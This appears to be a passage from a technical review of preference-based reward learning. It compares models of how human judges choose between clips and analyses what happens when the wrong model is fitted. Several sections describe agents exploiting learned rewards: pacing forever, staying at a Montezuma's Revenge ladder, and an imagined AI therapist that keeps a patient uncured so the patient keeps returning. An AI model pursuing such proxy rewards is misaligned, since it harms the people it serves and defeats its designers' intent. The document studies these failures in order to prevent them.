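If two clips start in the same state, Φ(start) cancels, so no comparison between them can distinguish the two explanations. If the starts differ, Φ(start) cancels in every pair only if Φ is the same for all states, in which case the shaping changes nothing.

In the road example, suppose a judge has a reward of −1 for each move and an accurate forecast. If Φ is again minus the distance, the rewards become 0 and −2, and the forecast becomes 0 everywhere. The table compares the scores under both explanations.

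| Clip | True reward and forecast | Shaped reward and forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5→4→3 | −5 | 0 |
| 5→6→7 | −9 | −4 |
| 9→8→7 | −9 | 0 |

The first two clips start in the same cell, and their scores differ by 4 under either explanation. The first and third clips start in different cells. For this pair, the true explanation predicts a preference of 0.98 for the clip that starts nearer the goal, and the shaped explanation predicts 0.50.

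This ambiguity can change the best behaviour even in the original environment if the forecast can take any value after the task ends. Suppose an agent stands at a junction between two treasure chests, one worth 10 and the other worth 1, and opening either ends the task. The learner can explain every choice between clips that start at the junction by giving both chests a reward of 0 and forecasting 10 after one and 1 after the other. When it discards the forecast, both chests have the same learned reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the better one. Fixing the forecast at 0 after the end prevents this error. So does asking the judge to compare clips that begin after a chest is open, because a judge who expects no further reward is indifferent between them.

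Pairs that start in different states and end in the same one are the most informative, because the different starts prevent shaping and the shared end removes the forecast. The pairs in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment all shared a start, so no number of them would have separated reward from forecast.

Adding a number for the starting state, as Marklund and Van Roy suggest, would bring this ambiguity back. If that number can take any value, it can absorb Φ(start) just as the forecast absorbs Φ(end). The extended model includes the deterministic form of regret, so it cannot recover more than that form does. This drawback matters because the people in the delivery game did take the start into account.

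### History-dependent reward: scores without steps

Suppose now that the judge adds up rewards that may depend on everything earlier in the clip, and follows the logistic rule. The learner can use comparisons with one reference clip to work out how far each clip's score is from the reference clip's. This gives the score of every clip of the length shown, up to an additive constant. If the judge's choices had no noise, the learner would recover only the order of the scores.

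The scores do not determine how much each step contributed. With three-move clips, the learner can add 100 to the reward for the first move and subtract 100 from the reward for the second, whatever those moves are, without changing any total. More generally, it can add Ψ(history after the move) − Ψ(history before it) to each reward, where Ψ is any function that equals 0 for the empty history and for complete clips. This is potential shaping with the history in place of the state. An agent trained on the altered rewards would have a strong reason to end its task after one move, although no judge expressed a preference for doing so.

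Comparing clips of different lengths would settle how a clip's reward is divided among its moves. If the judge compares a three-move clip with its own first two moves, the log-odds of the choice give the reward for the third move. But these comparisons don't determine the reward for histories longer than the clips, because an unrestricted reward can take any value on them. In the corridor, for instance, the bonus remains unknown if every clip is too short to include both the key and the door.

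Learning about longer histories requires a limit on how reward depends on them. A hidden state like that of Early and colleagues sets such a limit if it can take only a few values. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) show what a learner can recover when a finite automaton assigns a value to every sequence of events. The automaton has a fixed number of memory states, each with a value, and a rule for moving between them after each event.

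Their algorithm, REMAP, queries a teacher about which of two sequences has the higher value, or whether the values are equal. It gives two sequences the same memory state if no continuation tested so far separates them. REMAP submits each complete automaton to the teacher, who either confirms that it is correct or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong, along with that sequence's true value. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton and that the number of queries grows only polynomially. Because the automaton includes the rule for moving between memory states, it can be used to value sequences far longer than any in the queries.

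Besides comparisons, this guarantee requires a teacher who never errs, a learner who knows the possible values in advance, and corrections that reveal actual values, which comparisons alone cannot do. If a person cannot check a whole automaton, Hsiung and colleagues replace the check with tests on randomly sampled sequences, which give an automaton that is probably right about most sequences. Their teacher compares the values attached to the final memory states, whereas a judge who follows the standard model adds up the rewards along the way.

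A narrower problem is choosing between two finite-memory models that are already specified. For models of environments, Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that either proves that a way of collecting data can never separate the two or finds a shortest experiment that separates them. It agreed with an exhaustive search on all 3,700 pairs they tried. Researchers would have to adapt it to comparisons of clips before using it to choose between models of a judge.

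### What each assumption recovers and requires

The table assumes unlimited answers from a judge who follows the stated model.

| Model of the judge | What the learner recovers | What stays ambiguous | What the model requires of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | With logistic noise and clips of all lengths, every reward. Without noise, sometimes not even the best behaviour | A constant if all clips have the same length; the discount factor if they have one move | Ignores everything outside the clip |
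| Regret | The optimal policies, even without noise; A* with logistic noise | The reward, up to shaping and its division among chance outcomes | Knows the best behaviour and judges decisions apart from luck |
| Bootstrapped return | The reward up to scale and a constant, from varied clips with different starts | Shaping, if the clips in each pair share a start | Has a fixed forecast for each end state, which may be wrong |
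| History-dependent reward, unrestricted | With logistic noise, the score of every clip of the length shown, up to a constant | The division among steps, if all clips have the same length; all longer histories | Almost nothing beyond the logistic rule |
| History-dependent value, finite memory | The whole automaton, if the teacher also corrects mistakes | Nothing, when the teacher checks the automaton exactly | Values every sequence by a small automaton and never errs |

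Unrestricted history dependence assumes the least about the judge, and under it comparisons reveal nothing beyond the clips shown. The other models recover more because each rules out some ways of judging. Under the regret model, the best behaviour can be recovered even from a judge who makes no revealing mistakes, because the model assumes that the judge already knows that behaviour. The bootstrapped return model doesn't require the judge to know it, but assumes that the judge's forecast for a given end state is the same whatever the agent does in the clip.

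If the assumption is false, unlimited data make the learner certain of a wrong answer. For example, this happens when the learner assumes that Ben judges by regret, but Ben wrongly believes that the row of cells wraps around.

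## What goes wrong when the wrong model is fitted

Researchers rarely know how their judges' choices depended on reward, so they may fit the wrong preference model. Some of these mistakes leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged, but others can lead it to the worst behaviour the environment allows, however much data it has.

### Summed reward fitted to choices that follow regret

If people judge by regret, a freely fitted summed reward is an estimate of the optimal advantage A*, and the agent then trains on it as though it were the reward. Knox and colleagues prove that if the estimate is exact, the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. A best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has less, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0, and it collects that only by taking best actions throughout. The discount factor doesn't change the optimal policies,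 because the best possible future is worth 0 from every state.

An agent learns faster by trial and error when advantages serve as its reward, since it finds out at once whether an action was a mistake. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 grids, an agent learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless simulated comparisons than from the true reward, and faster still from exact advantages. The researchers suggest that this is why the standard method works so well in practice although it describes people poorly.

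Errors in the estimate can cause problems when they move the highest advantage in a state away from 0. In the road example, the exact advantages are 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. Comparisons between equally long clips can't rule out a constant added to both. If the constant is 0.9, a step forward and a step back total −0.2, so the agent still walks to the goal. If it is 1.1, they total 0.2, and the agent can earn more by pacing back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

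Knox and colleagues generalise this to any loop, meaning a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, the total reward of these loops can accidentally bias an agent towards carrying on or towards finishing. The agent will never finish if it can find a loop with a positive total, and it will always finish if every loop has a negative total, even when people wanted it to carry on.

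A simpler way to use the same numbers is to choose the action with the highest number in each state. Adding a constant to the numbers doesn't change this "greedy" choice, and the agent needs no further training. Knox and colleagues compared it with treating the numbers as rewards in 1,080 runs, on 90 grids of at most ten cells with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated comparisons. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better, and in the other two both were near-optimal. (The paper's table summarising these predictions appears to have the two methods swapped.) When they shifted the numbers so that the highest in every state was exactly 0, the methods performed identically on all 90 grids.

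Treating the numbers as rewards is usually harmless on small grids, but when it does harm, the agent may never finish its task. Clips that run past the end of the task reduce the risk. On 30 larger grids, adding such clips significantly improved the agents that treated the numbers as rewards, at every dataset size above the smallest, which was 300 comparisons. The remedy assumes that people regard the time after the task as worth nothing, which Knox and colleagues point out may be false if finishing frees the agent for other useful work.

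In the 100-grid experiment, greedy choice outperformed every method with a training step, but it is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by summed reward, the fitted numbers are ordinary rewards, and choosing the highest one ignores later rewards. On the road, both moves would have a reward of −1, so greedy choice would not favor either direction.

### What this implies for language models

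The usual way of fine-tuning chatbots treats each reply as a complete task, although a conversation has many turns. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which resembles greedy choice. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision, since the reward in a task with many steps should accumulate over all of them. Comparisons of single replies cannot justify this choice, because under the summed-reward model they contain no information about the discount factor.

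The decision makes sense if people judge replies by regret. The fitted number for a reply is then its optimal advantage over the whole conversation, and the best reply is the one with the highest number, whatever the discount factor. For instance, a clarifying question might be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer later, and a judge who considered that later answer would already have given the question credit for it. The training program would stay the same, and only the meaning of its numbers would change.

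This is an interpretation that Knox and colleagues do not test on conversations, and it requires annotators to recognise which reply will lead to the best conversation. It would affect the program itself if developers compared clips of several turns, or wanted a reward function that a model could use to learn from the long-term results of its replies. Fitting a reward function by regret was already slow in the delivery game and would be much harder for conversation.

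### Regret fitted to choices that follow summed reward

Marklund and Van Roy ask what happens when a learner with unlimited data assumes people compare behaviour by one rule and they follow another. Their table shows whether the learned reward matches what people want, assuming the learner knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Partial return fitted | Regret fitted | Bootstrapped return fitted |
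|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return can fit choices based on partial return by setting the forecast to 0 everywhere, and choices based on regret by also using A* as the reward. In the regret row, "yes" means only that the learned reward ranks policies correctly in the current environment. The table leaves out the estimation errors that caused problems on the grids.

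The "no" in the top row comes from an example with two states, "good" and "bad". In either state the agent can stay or move to the other. In the good state, staying has a small penalty, here 0.1, and moving has a reward of 0. In the bad state, both actions have a reward of −1, so the best plan is to stay in the good state. But a judge who compares one-move clips from the good state only by their reward has a 0.52 probability of preferring the clip in which the agent moves. Marklund and Van Roy argue that a learner that assumes the judge's preferences reflect regret will conclude that moving is the best action in the good state, and will send the agent to the bad one.

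That conclusion is a little too strong if the comparisons include every pair of clips. In the regret model, some action in each state must have an advantage of 0, so the model cannot represent that everything in the bad state is worse. In the best fit for this example, both actions in the good state have an advantage of 0, so the agent has no reason to leave or to stay. In the bad state, one of the two equally poor actions gets 0 and the other gets −0.61, and the comparisons don't determine which one gets 0. The agent may therefore leave the good state by chance and then stay in the bad one for ever. A learner that assumed partial return would recover the rewards and stay in the good state.

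In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues simulated both mistakes on 100 grids. Each model did best on answers that followed its own rule. With 3,000 such answers per grid, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour on 96 grids and the partial-return model on 91. When they swapped the answers, the partial-return model did better on regret-based answers than the regret model did on partial-return answers. Wrongly assuming regret therefore seems riskier than wrongly assuming partial return. Knox and colleagues are not worried by this, because people don't appear to judge by partial return. But the later experiments with displayed numbers and training show that people can come much closer to judging that way, so the risk depends on what researchers ask of them.

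### Anticipated value recorded as reward

A learner that assumes partial return makes a different error when people add a forecast to the reward in a clip. It treats the forecast as part of the reward, and the result depends on which clips are in the data. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, one action has a reward of 0 and another 0.5. Suppose that in one pair of clips, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth −1. With these values added, the clips score 1 and −0.5, so people prefer the first with probability 0.82. If the data contain enough pairs like this, the learner will rank the worse action higher, even if people's forecasts are accurate.

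Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how bad the consequences can be. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0, which the agent leaves only with a small probability each time it tries;
- an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
- a goal state, with a large reward, which sends the agent back to the common state.

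The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step. Suppose the goal has a reward of 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 50. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 0.37 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, moving on earns 0.40 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there for ever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

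The paper proves that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, can cause this failure. The agent ends up with an average of −1 if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The paper also proves that ordinary reward learning can produce the most extreme mixture. If people compare single moves from the same state and judge by bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts, a learner who assumes partial return and gives each state one reward recovers the value function, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learner recovers a blend of reward and value.

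A* also contains information about the future, but it is much safer as a reward. It compares each move with the best one available, so going back to repeat progress loses at least as much reward as the progress gains. If value is used as the reward, the agent receives reward every time it visits a promising state. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to the states people want but can easily stay in states that merely lead to them.

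The paper gives one real example and one imagined one. The real one comes from a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder on its way to a key, but with a reward learned from human feedback, it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The imagined example is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming.

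The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example. The ladder shows that something similar can happen elsewhere, but not how often. In the delivery game, the end value counted for 0.41 more than the start value. A free summed reward cannot fit this excess harmlessly, but nobody seems to have measured whether the excess would be large enough to trap an agent.

A similar confusion occurs in training language models to reason. Kim, Cho and colleagues note that many automatic systems label an intermediate step of a solution by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. This label estimates the step's value, but developers often use it as the step's reward. That use would be risky, by Marklund and colleagues' argument, if a model could keep collecting reward for promising steps without giving an answer.

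### A history-dependent reward fitted to choices that follow regret

No published experiment seems to have fitted a history-dependent reward to choices known to follow regret, so the effects of this mistake must be inferred from the models. Regret is a sum of one number per move, so a Markov reward can already reproduce the choices. Making the reward depend on history doesn't improve the fit with unlimited data, but it makes the reward harder to learn and use.

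The most obvious problem with fitting a history-dependent reward unnecessarily is that it takes more data. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, a Markov reward has up to 400 values to estimate. If the reward can also depend on the two previous moves, it has up to 6,400. A neural network can reduce the data needed by sharing information between similar histories, but it then has to learn which differences between histories don't matter. The agent may also need memory to earn the fitted reward, even though the task doesn't require it.

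The fitted reward can also treat progress towards the goal as a goal in itself. Suppose people compare two-move clips on the road by regret, and the researchers include clips that run past the end. The following rewards fit every answer perfectly.

| Previous move in the clip | Move towards the goal | Move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 |
| Towards the goal | 0 | −2 |
| Away from the goal | 3 | 1 |

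Two moves towards the goal total 0, one in each direction total −2 in either order, and two moves away total −4. These are exactly the scores regret gives. But an agent trained on these rewards can step back for −2, step forward again for 3, and repeat this forever, gaining 1 each time. It earns more by recovering from setbacks than by reaching the goal, although the judges disliked every setback. A Markov reward that fits the same answers does not allow this, because the clips past the end fix its constant.

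One-move clips would also close the loophole, since they would show that the penalty for a first move away is 2, not 5. A network trained with a penalty on large numbers might avoid the loophole even without them. Still, the example shows that checking a history-dependent reward on new clips of the same length is not enough.

The fitted reward is also specific to the environment in which people judged the clips, as is a Markov reward that encodes A*. If the goal moves to the other end of the road, the reward will still be higher for steps towards the old goal. Fitting regret with one penalty for all moves avoids this.

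### Learning a policy without a reward

If people judge by regret and the environment won't change, it may be unnecessary to recover a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit a policy directly to the comparisons. They rely on the same link between advantages and action probabilities as Cho and colleagues:

A*(s, a) = α × ln π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how much reward the agent gets for varied behaviour. A clip's score is then α times the sum of the log probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions, discounted if the task uses discounting. The program adjusts the policy until these scores predict people's choices.

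Suppose that on the road, with α equal to 1, the policy moves towards the goal with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.13 and −2.13. The walk from 5 to 3 scores −0.25 and the walk from 5 to 7 scores −4.25, so the predicted preference is 0.98, as in the regret model. No constant can be added to all the advantages, because the probabilities in each state would no longer sum to 1, and this removes the ambiguity that caused the pacing agent's error.

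Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the model. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training chatbots on comparisons, is the special case of this method in which each clip is a single action and both clips start in the same state.

The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips of 64 steps that a program had labelled by regret. The main alternative fitted a summed reward to the same labels and then trained an agent on it, so it used estimated advantages as rewards. With one comparison for every two clips and direct access to the robot's state, the new method outperformed the earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as the main alternative on most tasks and took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5. These results suggest that the advantage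 of skipping the reward extends beyond grids, though the two methods differ in more than their use of A*.

Hejna and colleagues also used the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for their transformer. This is the closest published comparison between a method based on regret and one based on history.

| Robot and recorded behaviour | Summed Markov reward | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
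|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Neither approach consistently scores better. Hejna and colleagues suspect that their method did badly on the second dataset because one person had labelled it using rules planned in advance, which may not have followed regret. They also had so few human answers that they first trained a model to predict people's choices from entire clips, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. That model could have learned any dependence on history in the answers. The scores therefore don't show how much worse the results get when a history-based model is fitted to answers that follow regret, or the reverse.

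An agent that learns only a policy has no reward from which to work out new behaviour if the controls or the map change. It also cannot use a reward to discover better behaviour than its judges knew about, so it inherits their false beliefs about the environment. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving less weight to the losing clip in each pair, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. The method also requires the judge's discount factor.

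### Choosing a model now

The choice of model matters for agents that take many steps, but hardly at all for a chatbot that learns from comparisons of single replies.

Partial return is a reasonable choice if the agent will work only in the environment people saw, and if the judges had no strong reason to favour clips merely for ending in a good position. The data should include clips that run past the end of the task. Researchers can also check for unwanted loops without knowing how people judged the clips. In a small environment, they can calculate which loop scores highest under the fitted reward before they train the agent. In a large one, they can watch the trained agent for behaviour that it repeats without finishing the task.

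Mistaking value for reward calls for the most caution, because it can produce the worst possible behaviour and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. If researchers suspect that people are judging clips by where they are heading, they can make both clips in each pair end in the same state, so that the forecasts cancel. They can instead fit bootstrapped return, which is the safest choice in Marklund and Van Roy's table. However, it needs more data, and nobody seems to have tried it with a freely fitted forecast on human answers.

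Regret is a better choice when the judges know the task well and the researchers can calculate or learn the best behaviour. It is a poor choice if the judges were told to consider only what happens within the clip. Contrastive Preference Learning makes regret practical for robots, but only if developers don't need a reusable reward.

A history-dependent reward is worth the trouble when designers can say what the agent needs to remember, such as whether it has a key. They can then add that fact to the state and test whether this improves predictions of new choices, including choices between clips of different lengths.
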